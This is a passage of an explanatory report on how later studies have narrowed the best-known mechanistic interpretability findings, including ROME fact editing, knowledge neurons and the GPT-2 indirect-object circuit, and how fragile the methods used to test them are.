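# How Interpretability Research Should Revise Its Best-Known Mechanistic Claims

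## What are mechanistic claims, and which ones does the field build on?

Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a neural network's behaviour by identifying its internal parts and what they compute. Engineers design the procedure that trains a network, but they do not write the rules that the trained network follows. Training encodes those rules in billions of numbers, and researchers try to recover the rules from the numbers. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe's history of the field in *Mechanistic?* (2024), Chris Olah coined the term in 2020, in a series of web articles by OpenAI researchers about networks that classify images. Members of that group later moved to Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and began studying language models. Their 2021 definition compares the work to reconstructing readable source code from a compiled program.

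Later studies have narrowed or disputed several of the field's best-known findings. To follow these disputes, readers need to know a little about what a language model computes, which experiments researchers run on it, and how much researchers can conclude from each one.

### What a language model computes

A language model takes in a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of a word. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers then changes step by step. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the two kinds of component in each layer of a transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude. Attention heads move information between positions in the text. For each token, a head computes a set of weights over the tokens and uses them to add up information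 from those positions. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, works on one position at a time. It expands the list into a longer one, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and compresses the result. The entries of the longer list are the neurons. The numbers a component produces for a particular text are its activations.

Heads and MLPs both add their output to the same running list, which researchers call the residual stream. Leaving aside some rescaling, its state after layer ℓ is

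h(ℓ) = h(0) + Σ [attention output(k) + MLP output(k)], summed over layers k = 1 to ℓ,

where h(0) is the list the model started with. After the last layer the model converts the final list into probabilities for the next token. Much of the field's experimental work rests on this sum. Because each component contributes a separate term, a researcher can delete or swap one term and let the rest of the computation run. The later layers then compute from an altered sum, however, so a deletion also changes what they do.

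### Four ways of studying the inside

Probing is the oldest of the four methods in common use. A researcher records a layer's activations on many sentences, labels each sentence for some property, such as past or present tense, and trains a simple classifier (the probe) to predict the label from the activations. High accuracy shows that the layer contains the information, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues point out that a layer may hold leftovers from earlier processing that later computation doesn't use. A flexible enough probe can also score well by memorising. The standard check is to train the same probe on random labels and subtract that accuracy from its accuracy on the real labels.

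The next two methods intervene. Ablation removes a component's output, or overwrites it with zero or an average value, to see what changes. Activation patching copies a component's activation from one run into another. If M stands for some measure of performance, such as the probability of the right answer, the effect of a component is

effect = M(normal run) − M(run with the component's activation replaced).

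Researchers use both methods to find circuits: subsets of the network's components and connections that are said to carry out a particular task.

Sparse autoencoders address a different problem, which is that single neurons are poor units of explanation. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. One proposed reason is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by letting the features overlap. A feature here is a direction or unit in the activations that is said to represent one concept. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to express the first network's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set and to reconstruct the activations from those features. People or other language models then name each feature after looking at the texts on which it is most active.

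### What a single ablation establishes

In an invented example, a model given the prompt "The opposite of hot is" assigns "cold" a probability of 0.8. A researcher runs the model again with the output of one attention head set to zero and nothing else changed, and the probability of "cold" falls to 0.3. The head's necessity score, as Barez and colleagues define it, is 1 − 0.3/0.8, or about 0.63.

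The researcher has learned that the model's answer depends on the head, at least on this prompt and with this kind of removal. No probe could have established that. But if the same removal also cuts "Paris" from 0.8 to 0.3 after "The capital of France is", the head has no special tie to opposites. Or if the researcher overwrites the head's output with its average over many texts, and the probability of "cold" only falls to 0.7, then most of the original damage came from feeding the later layers an unnatural value. Other parts of the network must also be raising the probability of "cold", because the 0.3 left after the original removal is far above chance for a model that chooses among tens of thousands of tokens.

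The drop also doesn't show what the head contributes. The head might look up the opposite, detect that the sentence needs one, or just pass along the word "hot". Conversely, a head whose removal changes nothing may still help produce the answer when the network runs intact, because networks often have redundant routes to the same answer.

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, ran a more demanding version of this experiment on three real models. In one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, zeroing five attention heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer on clock-time sums by 1.875 nats, equivalent to multiplying the probability by about 0.15. The largest drop on any other type of task was 0.486 nats. Restoring the leading head's normal activation while the model processed the prompt reversed 82 per cent of the ablation damage. Simple classifiers could also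 identify a prompt's task type from the selected heads, with accuracies between 0.77 and 0.91.

That looks like strong evidence that some heads select the operation, but Quirke's next test did not support it. Quirke copied the activation from a time-addition prompt into a time-subtraction prompt. If the activation held something like an instruction to add, the model should have shifted towards adding. The copy raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209, but copying from a control prompt that asked for the same computation as the target raised it by 1.338. The activation carried broad context between prompts, but not the operation. About eight of the fifteen model-and-task combinations went through the full test, and Quirke found no clean transfer in any of them. An operation that can be moved between prompts may still exist in components or settings that the study did not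 cover.

### Four kinds of claim

The experiments support claims of different strength, which are easy to run together in a title or an abstract.

| Claim | Applied to the invented head | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Information is present | The head's activation distinguishes questions about opposites from other text | A probe that clearly beats the same probe trained on random labels |
| The part affects behaviour | Removing the head makes "cold" less likely | Ablation or patching, compared with removing random heads |
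| The part is the mechanism | The head looks up the opposite of a word | Interventions that test what the head computes and rule out rival accounts |
| The mechanism is general | The head does this for other words and phrasings, and other models have a counterpart | Tests on new prompts, training runs and models |

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw the same distinctions for refusal, a chatbot's declining to answer a harmful request, and tie them to a ladder of causal questions from the statistics literature. If activations at some layer predict refusal, a researcher may conclude that refusal is decodable there. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher may conclude that the intervention works under the conditions tested. Neither result shows that the layer is the refusal mechanism, or that the intervention will still work against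 a new way of getting round the model's safeguards. Similarly, a sparse autoencoder provides one economical way of rewriting the activations, but this does not show that its features are the model's own, unique set of concepts.

It is easy to slide from one mechanistic claim to another because, as Joshi and colleagues observe, "mechanism", "feature" and "circuit" refer to different quantities in different papers. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Quirke, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) list mistaking hypotheses for conclusions among the field's recurring failures. According to Barez and colleagues, the claim that an intervention changes a behaviour is much weaker than the claim that someone has identified the mechanism behind it.

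Even a good mechanism claim may hold only where researchers tested it. One of the clearest such claims concerns induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence, such as predicting C after A B C A B. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues studied a two-layer model with attention heads and no MLPs. They found that one head copies information about each token to the next position, and that a second head uses this information to find what followed B last time. Barez and colleagues accept that these two heads are sufficient for induction in that small model. They add that the mechanism is more complex in larger models, though the core principle survives. So the third claim in the table is secure for one small network, and the fourth holds in a looser form.

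### Flagship claims

A flagship claim is a widely cited finding that other researchers treat as established and build on. Four matter most in this report. In 2022 Meng and colleagues reported that language models retrieve facts, such as the city where a landmark stands, from MLPs in particular layers. In 2023 Wang and colleagues described a circuit of attention heads in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, that identifies the indirect object of a sentence. The model uses it to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Superposition, which Elhage and colleagues set out in 2022, is the standard explanation of why single neurons are hard to interpret. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues reported that sparse autoencoders recover features that each stand for a single concept in a small model, and in 2024 Templeton and colleagues reported the same for Claude 3 Sonnet.

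A finding gains this standing through teaching, follow-up research, software and benchmarks, as well as citations. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that popular tutorials often begin their account of the language-model literature in 2021 or 2022, which leaves newcomers with a short list of founding results and little of the earlier research that had met the same problems. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) directs readers who want the foundational research to the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's website for its interpretability work. After Bricken and colleagues published their sparse features, Saphra and Wiegreffe list eleven further works on the method from 2024 alone. The indirect-object sentences became a standard dataset for testing new ways of finding circuits, and the Neuronpedia website lets anyone trace features interactively. A researcher can then depend on a finding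 without ever having weighed the evidence for it. Press coverage can also carry the finding to people who do not follow the technical literature and are the least likely to hear of a correction.

Surveys also repeat findings, sometimes several pages away from their caveats, so someone who reads only one section can miss the qualification. Barez and colleagues state in their introduction to transformers that MLPs often perform "factual knowledge retrieval", citing Meng and colleagues. In their discussion of limitations, they use the same study as an example of how an analysis can find one real causal pathway and miss others.

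### Where the field publishes

In journal publishing, reviewers read a paper before it appears, the journal keeps a fixed version, and editors can attach a correction or retraction. Mechanistic interpretability developed mostly outside this system. Until mid-2023, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, researchers shared most of their work on blogs, on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, on Discord and Slack, or at invite-only workshops. Some argued against formal publication altogether because they thought it would speed up dangerous AI capabilities. The community has since moved towards the large machine-learning conferences, which use peer review. The field's flagship claims appeared in both kinds of venue. The indirect-object circuit was presented at one of those conferences, while Bricken and colleagues published their sparse-feature results on Anthropic's website.

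That website also carries work presented as provisional. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) asks readers to treat its results like a colleague's preliminary remarks at a lab meeting, and says the team will probably never write papers about some of them. These updates also include revisions to earlier work. In *Circuits Updates* (2025), Olah reconsidered the 2021 paper on transformer circuits in terms of features, which the team could not yet extract when it wrote that paper.

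Replications are just as scattered. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, published on the company's own site, repeats Anthropic's circuit-tracing method and reports results consistent with the original. GreaterWrong's *transformer circuits* page, an index of forum posts, lists an open-source replication of another Anthropic paper from October 2024. Reviewers of the literature have adapted to this. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) includes preprints and technical reports as evidence alongside peer-reviewed papers, and Barez and colleagues colour-code their citations to show which works have passed formal review.

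The informal habits have advantages. Criticism can appear within days, and Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, credit open online communities with many of the field's advances. Peer review does not guarantee reliable claims either. Lan and colleagues describe two reviewed papers that gave contradictory accounts of how a network produced the same behaviour. A third paper later showed that each account was partly right and that the methods used had made the two impossible to compare. But Lan and colleagues worry that a failed replication or a sharp objection may sit in a forum thread or a Discord server, where only people who already follow the right researchers will see it.

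Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, describe a recurring pattern: a paper uses causal language without stating its assumptions, later work shows that one of those assumptions fails, and the field records this as a hazard of the method. Researchers who run that kind of experiment learn to be careful. But the original claim can remain unchanged in tutorials, surveys and software, and in the minds of people outside the field, some of whom now weigh such findings as evidence about safety. The question is what the field owes these readers when a well-known claim weakens: how the original paper should have worded it, who should retest it, and where readers should be able to find out that it has changed.

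## Are facts stored where the early studies said?

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) makes the field's clearest localization claim, which is a claim that some function or fact depends on a particular part of the network. It concluded that GPT-style models recall facts from MLPs in the middle layers while processing the last token of the subject's name. One supporting experiment traced where information about a fact passes through the network, and another rewrote the fact by changing a single layer. The tracing result has held up fairly well for some families of models. The rewriting result turned out to be poor evidence of location, because the same kind of edit also works in layers where tracing finds little sign of the fact.

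### How causal tracing works

Meng and colleagues treated a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "the Space Needle", "is located in" and "Seattle". They ran GPT-2 XL, the 48-layer version of GPT-2, three times on a prompt containing the subject and the relation.

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the researchers save every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent the subject's tokens before the first layer. The model then usually loses the right answer.
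3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back the clean activation at one layer and one token. The later layers compute from there.

The indirect effect of that activation is the amount of the right answer it brings back:

IE = P(object, with noise and the activation restored) − P(object, with noise only).

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct object by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject, regained 8.7 points, almost half the loss. When the researchers restored MLP and attention outputs separately, the effect at the last subject token peaked at 6.6 points for MLPs and 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

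The team also tested whether recall needed the MLPs' computation or whether the MLPs were merely near the information. They restored an early activation but held the MLP outputs at that token to their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers then no longer helped, while restoring higher layers worked almost as well as before. The MLPs between those layers were therefore adding something that recall needed. Freezing attention in the same way did not produce this pattern.

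Based on these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that each middle-layer MLP takes in a representation of the subject and adds memorised properties of it to the residual stream, and that attention later copies the sum to the end of the prompt. This goes a step beyond the data, because tracing shows which activations carry information during a run, while a claim about storage concerns the weights, which stay the same between runs.

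### The edit offered as confirmation

To test the storage claim, the team wrote new facts into the weights with a method they called Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME. It treats the second weight matrix of an MLP, W, as a memory that returns a value when multiplied by a key. The key k* is the pattern of neuron activations at the last token of "Space Needle", averaged over several texts. The value v* is an MLP output that makes the model answer "Paris", which the researchers find by optimisation. They then change the matrix to

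Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ,

where C summarises typical keys, so that the change disturbs other inputs as little as possible, and Λ is scaled so that Ŵk* = v*. The new matrix therefore returns the "Paris" value for the Space Needle.

ROME worked well. After editing, GPT-2 XL gave the new object a higher probability than the true one for essentially all of the 7,500 false facts tested, and in 96.4 per cent of paraphrased prompts. For similar subjects that the edit should have left alone, the true object was more probable 75.4 per cent of the time, compared with 78.1 per cent before editing. Edits also generalised best at the last subject token and in the middle layers, the locations that tracing had identified. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that they understood not only "*where* factual associations are stored, but also *how*".

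*Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021) made a related claim about individual neurons in BERT, an earlier Google model that fills in blanks. The researchers scored each MLP neuron by gradually raising its activation from zero to its normal value and adding up the effect on the right answer. They kept the high-scoring neurons that recurred across different phrasings of a fact. Setting these "knowledge neurons" to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29 per cent on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31 per cent. Rewriting the associated weights installed a new fact in 34.4 per cent of attempts, compared with none for random neurons.

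Dai and colleagues reported an average of 4.13 neurons per fact in BERT, but they had adjusted their threshold until the average fell between two and five, so the figure doesn't show how compactly BERT stores facts. They also found most of these neurons in BERT's top layers, while Meng and colleagues pointed to the middle layers of GPT-2 XL. The two results do not strictly conflict, since Dai and colleagues looked at the position of the missing answer and Meng and colleagues looked at the position of the subject. Dai and colleagues called their editing studies preliminary.

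### Edits succeed where tracing finds little

If editing works because it reaches the place where a fact is stored, it should work best at the layers where tracing finds that fact. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this fact by fact, using 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers, completes correctly. They measured the tracing effect at each layer as the fraction of the probability lost to noise that restoration recovered. In the Space Needle example, noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001, so restoring it to 0.462 would score 0.5. They then edited each fact at nine different layers with ROME and measured how far the probability of the new, false object rose towards 1.

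At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 per cent. Many facts had their strongest traces in layers 1–3 or 16–20, but ROME could edit them at layer 6.

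Meng and colleagues had missed this because they compared averages. Averaged over all facts, tracing effects and edit quality both peak in the middle layers. That agreement doesn't show whether the facts with strong traces at a given layer are the easiest to edit there.

ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues found the same lack of connection with other measures of success, another dataset, GPT-2 XL and other editing methods. They also tried four further editing tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across all these conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variation on average, which left plenty for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 points. It added the most in an artificial task that trained the model to give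 the right answer despite a noised subject, which closely copies the tracing experiment.

### Which inference failed

Changing a model's answer by editing a layer does not show that the layer stored the original answer. Someone can change the date a newspaper prints by altering the reporter's notes, the page layout or the printing plate, so a successful change to the plate does not show that the date originated there. ROME has the same weakness because its optimisation looks for any MLP output that produces "Paris", and no step depends on the layer having held "Seattle".

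*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes one way an edit can succeed whether or not the edited weights contain the fact. A rank-one edit can activate a normally dormant pathway. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), which applied ROME to a model with a different design, says ROME starts from the observation that any linear transformation can serve as an associative memory. If so, a successful edit shows that a matrix can hold a new association, but not that it held the old one.

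*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) showed that edits can work better at a predicted location than at random ones without being good evidence for that location. The paper studied truthfulness, so it bears on whether editing results can support claims about location, not on where facts are stored. Earlier researchers had used probes to pick 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads and had made its answers more truthful by adjusting them. When Wang and Veitch repeated this, adjusting the chosen heads worked clearly better than adjusting random ones. They then replaced the standard adjustment with the best one they could find by training, and random sets of 16 heads did about as well as the chosen set and about as well as retraining across all the heads. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five were just as effective. The chosen heads had done better at first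 because the crude standard adjustment suited them.

The middle layers may still contain the facts. Hase and colleagues say explicitly that tracing and editing may address different questions, namely where a model carries information during a run and where an outsider can best intervene. They suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do".

### Do the neurons hold knowledge?

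Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, questioned what the located parts contain. They applied the method of Dai and colleagues to grammar, using sentences in which "this" or "those" must agree with a noun. The method again picked out a few neurons in BERT's top layers, one for singular words and one for plural. Zeroing the plural neuron made plural words less likely, including words the search had not used, such as "several". It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which is not grammatically plural but often appears before plural nouns. Niu and colleagues concluded that the neurons track which words occur together, and that the method finds facts and grammar in much the same places.

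The effects were also too small to control the model's output. Suppressing the grammar neurons reversed the model's prediction in at most 5.2 per cent of cases. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite earlier tests in which edits to knowledge neurons succeeded in 1.66 to 47.86 per cent of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

ROME changes answers far more reliably, but Niu and colleagues found that its edits depend on how the prompt is worded. After an edit that changed Canada's capital to Rome, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After an edit that made it name a lawyer as the person to see for a toothache, it still named a dentist for "tooth pain". Niu and colleagues argue that MLPs store patterns of word use, which should not be called knowledge.

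The capital example is weaker evidence than it looks, because Meng and colleagues' account predicts the failure to reverse. They had already reported that ROME's edits run in one direction and that the model stores a fact and its reverse separately. The toothache example is harder to explain that way, because the direction stays the same and only the subject's wording changes. It suggests that the key k* is tied more to the subject's name than to the subject itself.

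Rephrasing a question can also change which knowledge neurons a search finds. *Knowledge Localization* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2024) searched for the neurons behind each fact separately for several phrasings, and measured what share of them turned up for more than one phrasing. With a fixed cut-off, 77 per cent of facts in LLaMA3-8b, a Meta model, had no stable set of neurons under any of the three search methods used. The figure was 42 per cent for GPT-2. These percentages depend on the cut-off, but an erasure test also supported the finding. For the unstable facts in LLaMA3-8b, the effect of erasing the neurons found with one phrasing almost never carried over to the others, with a generalisation score of 0.04, against 0.30 for stable facts. These results rule out the simplest version of the neuron claim, in which each fact has its own small set of neurons. Chen and colleagues propose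 instead that neurons correspond to queries, and that attention selects which ones to use.

### What survives of the original claim

Hase and colleagues thank Meng and Bau for discussing the methods and conclusions of their critique. Bau and Belinkov, two of the four people who wrote the 2022 paper, also co-wrote a later survey. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) accepts the critique's central point that the locations found by causal methods are not the best places to edit, but the survey still cites ROME as an example of localization being useful in practice.

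In a more modest reading of their 2022 result, Meng and colleagues also conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store a given fact equally well, and that several layers accumulate the information together. If so, we shouldn't expect a fact to be stored in a single layer, and we should expect edits to succeed throughout the middle range. But the conjecture doesn't cover the good results at GPT-J's layers 1 and 25, and it makes editing even less useful for locating a particular fact.

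The tracing results also depend on the method used. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, repeated the tracing on GPT-2 XL but swapped the subject for a similar one, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower, instead of adding noise. The peak in the middle MLPs hardly stood out with swapped subjects and was two to five times higher with noise. Restoring several adjacent layers together, as Meng and colleagues had done for MLPs, also gave a sharper peak than adding up the effects of single layers. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the model into states it never normally enters, though they do not call the original result illusory. In some arithmetic tasks, swapping gave the sharper peak. The evidence therefore looks stronger for where the effect peaks than for how concentrated it is.

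The location also depends on the model. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) traced facts in 17 models. GPT and LLaMA models showed the early MLP pattern, but in Alibaba's Qwen models and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, restoring attention in the earliest layers had the larger effect. The evidence for this exception is mixed, because severing the same attention layers barely reduced the effect. Choe and colleagues attributed this to the severing method, and found support for the attention account when they blocked the outputs of five layers at a time. The exception needs a test on more than their 100 facts per model, but it is enough to rule out a claim about transformers in general.

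### How recent papers describe the 2022 result

The most detailed recent study supports the early location but rejects the popular account of storage. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, asked which layers must process a subject before the model can answer. For 2,000 facts in each of two models, they first found the earliest layer after which the subject needed no further processing. On average this was layer 4.6 of 32 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and layer 8.0 of 36 in Qwen3 8B, which fits the earlier tracing work. They then searched for a minimal set of layers by giving the other layers activations from a different subject, such as Bill Gates in place of Angela Merkel.

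Almost every fact needed several layers. The title's "non-contiguous" describes Qwen better than LLaMA, since 78.6 per cent of Qwen's minimal sets skipped at least one layer, compared with 33.1 per cent of LLaMA's. In about 80 per cent of cases in both models, a second, deeper set of layers could also produce the answer, but Hochman and colleagues do not know whether the models use these deeper routes in ordinary runs. They suggest that the need for several steps explains the gap that Hase and colleagues found, because an edit can succeed by changing one necessary step, wherever the fact is stored. Hochman and colleagues call the view that specific MLP layers store facts "simplistic and misleading".

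Other papers still treat the early account as settled. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes factual recall through MLP layers as "empirically validated", citing two studies from 2023. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses the 2022 location as its reference point and finds it again in four models, including some that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In those models the effect is weaker and more spread out. Blocking the MLPs confirmed what tracing had found, so the paper does support the location. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) adapts the tracing method to models that send each token through only some of their MLPs.

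A third group accepts the result but narrows its scope. Choe and colleagues report that it holds for GPT models but not for Qwen. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (November 2026) points out that the standard account covers facts with a single right answer. When the answer depends on a date, such as who held an office in a given year, the model has to select among competing answers. In experiments, four models did this through two parallel routes.

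These descriptions differ partly because they concern different claims. The evidence for early and middle MLPs at the subject's last token is good in GPT and LLaMA models, and a paper can reasonably call this claim established. The evidence that a particular fact is stored in a particular layer, or in a handful of neurons, is poor. Papers that cite the 2022 study for "where facts are stored" rarely make clear which claim they mean.

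## Do the best-known circuits hold up when others examine them?

A circuit claim identifies a set of components that together produce a behaviour and specifies each one's role, so it goes further than a claim about where a fact is stored. The most studied example in language models comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). The paper examines how GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, performs indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Later tests have mostly supported the roles the paper assigned to the heads, but they have given less support to the simple algorithm it attributed to those heads and to its score for how well the circuit matches the model.

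### How the circuit works

The proposed algorithm finds the names in the sentence, discards any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. Wang and colleagues assigned these steps to 26 heads in seven classes.

| Class of head | Number | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next token |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Detect, at the second "John", that the name has occurred before |
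| Induction | 4 | Detect the same repetition, using what the previous token heads copied |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Pass on which name is the repeated one, so that the name movers give it less weight |
| Name mover | 3 | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Push against the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy the name if the name movers are missing |

The team found these heads by working backwards from the output. They ran the model on an IOI sentence, but replaced one head's output along one route with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names. They then measured how much this changed the logit difference, which is the logarithm of P("Mary")/P("John"). In the intact model, this difference averages 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

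They also tested what some of the heads compute. When they passed names through the weights of the name movers, the same name came out among the top five tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. This is evidence of copying that a simple ablation could not have provided. They analysed only the attention heads, not the MLPs, although the model could not do the task when they removed every MLP after the first layer.

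### Three tests of the whole circuit

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit as a whole by keeping its heads and replacing the output of every other head with that head's average over sentences with three unrelated names. F(M) is the average logit difference of the full model, and F(C) is that of the circuit alone.

- Faithfulness asks whether |F(M) − F(C)| is small. The gap was 0.46, so the circuit recovered 87 per cent of the model's logit difference.
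- Completeness asks whether the circuit and the model still agree after both lose the same set of heads, K. The gap |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small for every K. It was small for random sets and for whole classes of heads, but a search for the worst sets found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's entire score.
- Minimality asks whether every head matters in at least some setting. Each head changed the score by at least 1 per cent of the original logit difference.

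Wang and colleagues also tried a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, which was better than the published circuit's, but it did worse on completeness when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads. Faithfulness is therefore not enough to determine which heads belong in the circuit. The team also acknowledged that the published circuit fails the hardest tests.

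### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads when they removed all three name movers to check whether they had missed any similar heads. The logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads had started copying the name. Of the eight backup heads they included in the circuit, four had already behaved much like name movers before the removal, while the others had behaved differently, such as by copying both names equally. The team suspected that this redundancy came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns to work without them.

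This complicates any claim that a part is necessary. The three heads that contribute most directly to the right answer in the intact model would get a necessity score, as defined earlier, of about 0.05, because ablation measures the model after later layers have compensated for the damage. Makelov and colleagues cite a 2023 study by McGrath and colleagues that found the same kind of false negative in large language models.

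A claim that a component is necessary therefore needs to specify what else the researcher removed. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a network that contains two identical circuits, either of which can produce the answer. Removing only one doesn't change the answer, but a full explanation has to include both.

### The score depends on the ablation

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same IOI circuit in different ways. The original team had described the circuit as a set of connections between heads but had tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated connections, at the token positions the circuit specifies, the median score rose well above 100 per cent. The circuit alone favoured "Mary" more strongly than the full model did, so it must leave out something that normally weakens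 this effect.

The score fell when the researchers replaced activations with those from a single other sentence instead of an average, and when they ablated at every token position. Some combinations of choices gave values below zero, which means that the circuit rated the wrong name as more likely than the right one. The order of the arithmetic also mattered, since averaging the percentages for individual prompts gave a much higher figure than dividing one average by the other.

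Scores also varied widely between prompts under a single method. A few ran to tens of thousands of per cent, but these extremes mean little, because the ratio becomes very large whenever the full model rates the two names almost equally likely. The spread among ordinary prompts is more worrying, because the middle half of the scores covered a range of up to 50 percentage points. Although the circuit matches the full model on average, it fails to do so on many individual prompts.

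Miller and colleagues think the ablation partly defines the task, so no single ablation is correct. Setting activations to zero destroys the information that the next word should be a name, so a circuit must include the heads that compute this information to pass the test. Replacing activations with their average over similar sentences preserves the information, and the circuit only has to determine which name comes next.

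Miller and colleagues demonstrated that the choice of ablation matters, using tiny networks compiled from known programs. Earlier researchers had defined the true circuit by zero ablation but searched for it by swapping in activations from other inputs, and three automatic methods had seemed to miss parts of it. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation for both, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly. The IOI task involves many more such choices, and a later study compared 15,840 specifications of it.

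### What happens when the sentences change

Wang and colleagues used their account of the circuit to predict when the model would fail. If the model works by detecting repeated names, repeating the right name should lead it to the wrong one. They inserted an extra sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", before the sentence in which John gives her something. The model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4 per cent. The prediction succeeded, although they concede that someone could have found such sentences without knowing about the circuit.

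Even when both names occurred twice, the model still ranked the right name higher in more than three quarters of cases. The three-step algorithm can't explain that, because discarding every repeated name leaves nothing to output. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran the circuit itself on such sentences and found that it did better than the model it was supposed to explain.

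| Sentences | Logit difference, full model | Logit difference, circuit | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Right name occurs twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Right name occurs three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The testing procedure caused this. Only "John" occurs twice in the original sentences, so the published circuit's only path into the duplicate token heads is from the second "John". The test ablates every other path, including the one from the second "Mary", so the heads can detect only that "John" is repeated, and the circuit gets the right answer. In the full model, several of these heads give roughly equal weight to both repetitions.

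Nainani and colleagues then repeated the search for a circuit on the new sentences. They found the same 26 heads, with 10 extra connections when the right name occurred twice and 20 when it occurred three times. No other head had a large enough direct effect on the output to count as a new name mover. The revised circuits recovered about 77 per cent of the model's logit difference. One previous token head gave most of its weight to whichever name came first, which seems to help the model choose between two repeated names. Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well, which is true of the set of heads but not of the published connections or the three-step algorithm.

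The order of the names also matters in ordinary IOI sentences. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each prompt. For each head, they looked for the smallest set of earlier contributions whose removal would stop it attending to a given token. The circuits fell into distinct clusters, and heads received different signals in different clusters. In GPT-2 small, the clusters depended heavily on which name came first, while in Pythia-160M, another small model, they depended on finer details of wording. When the researchers translated the task into other languages, the same components recurred but often carried language-specific signals.

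Miller and colleagues had also found that faithfulness was consistently higher for one name order than for the other. A circuit averaged over all the templates may therefore combine several mechanisms that share the same heads.

### An illusion or a discovery?

Explaining what one head passes to another requires a unit smaller than a whole head. The S-inhibition heads mainly pass on whether the repeated name came first or second, and a single direction in the activations could represent that. Makelov and colleagues looked for this direction with distributed alignment search, which trains a direction until patching along it changes the model's answer as if the names had swapped places.

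The search found such a direction even in the layer 8 MLP, which contributes almost nothing to the task. Patching along it removed 46.7 per cent of the logit difference on average, whereas patching the whole MLP slightly increased the difference. Most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that the MLP's output weights ignore, and without that part the patch removed only 13.5 per cent.

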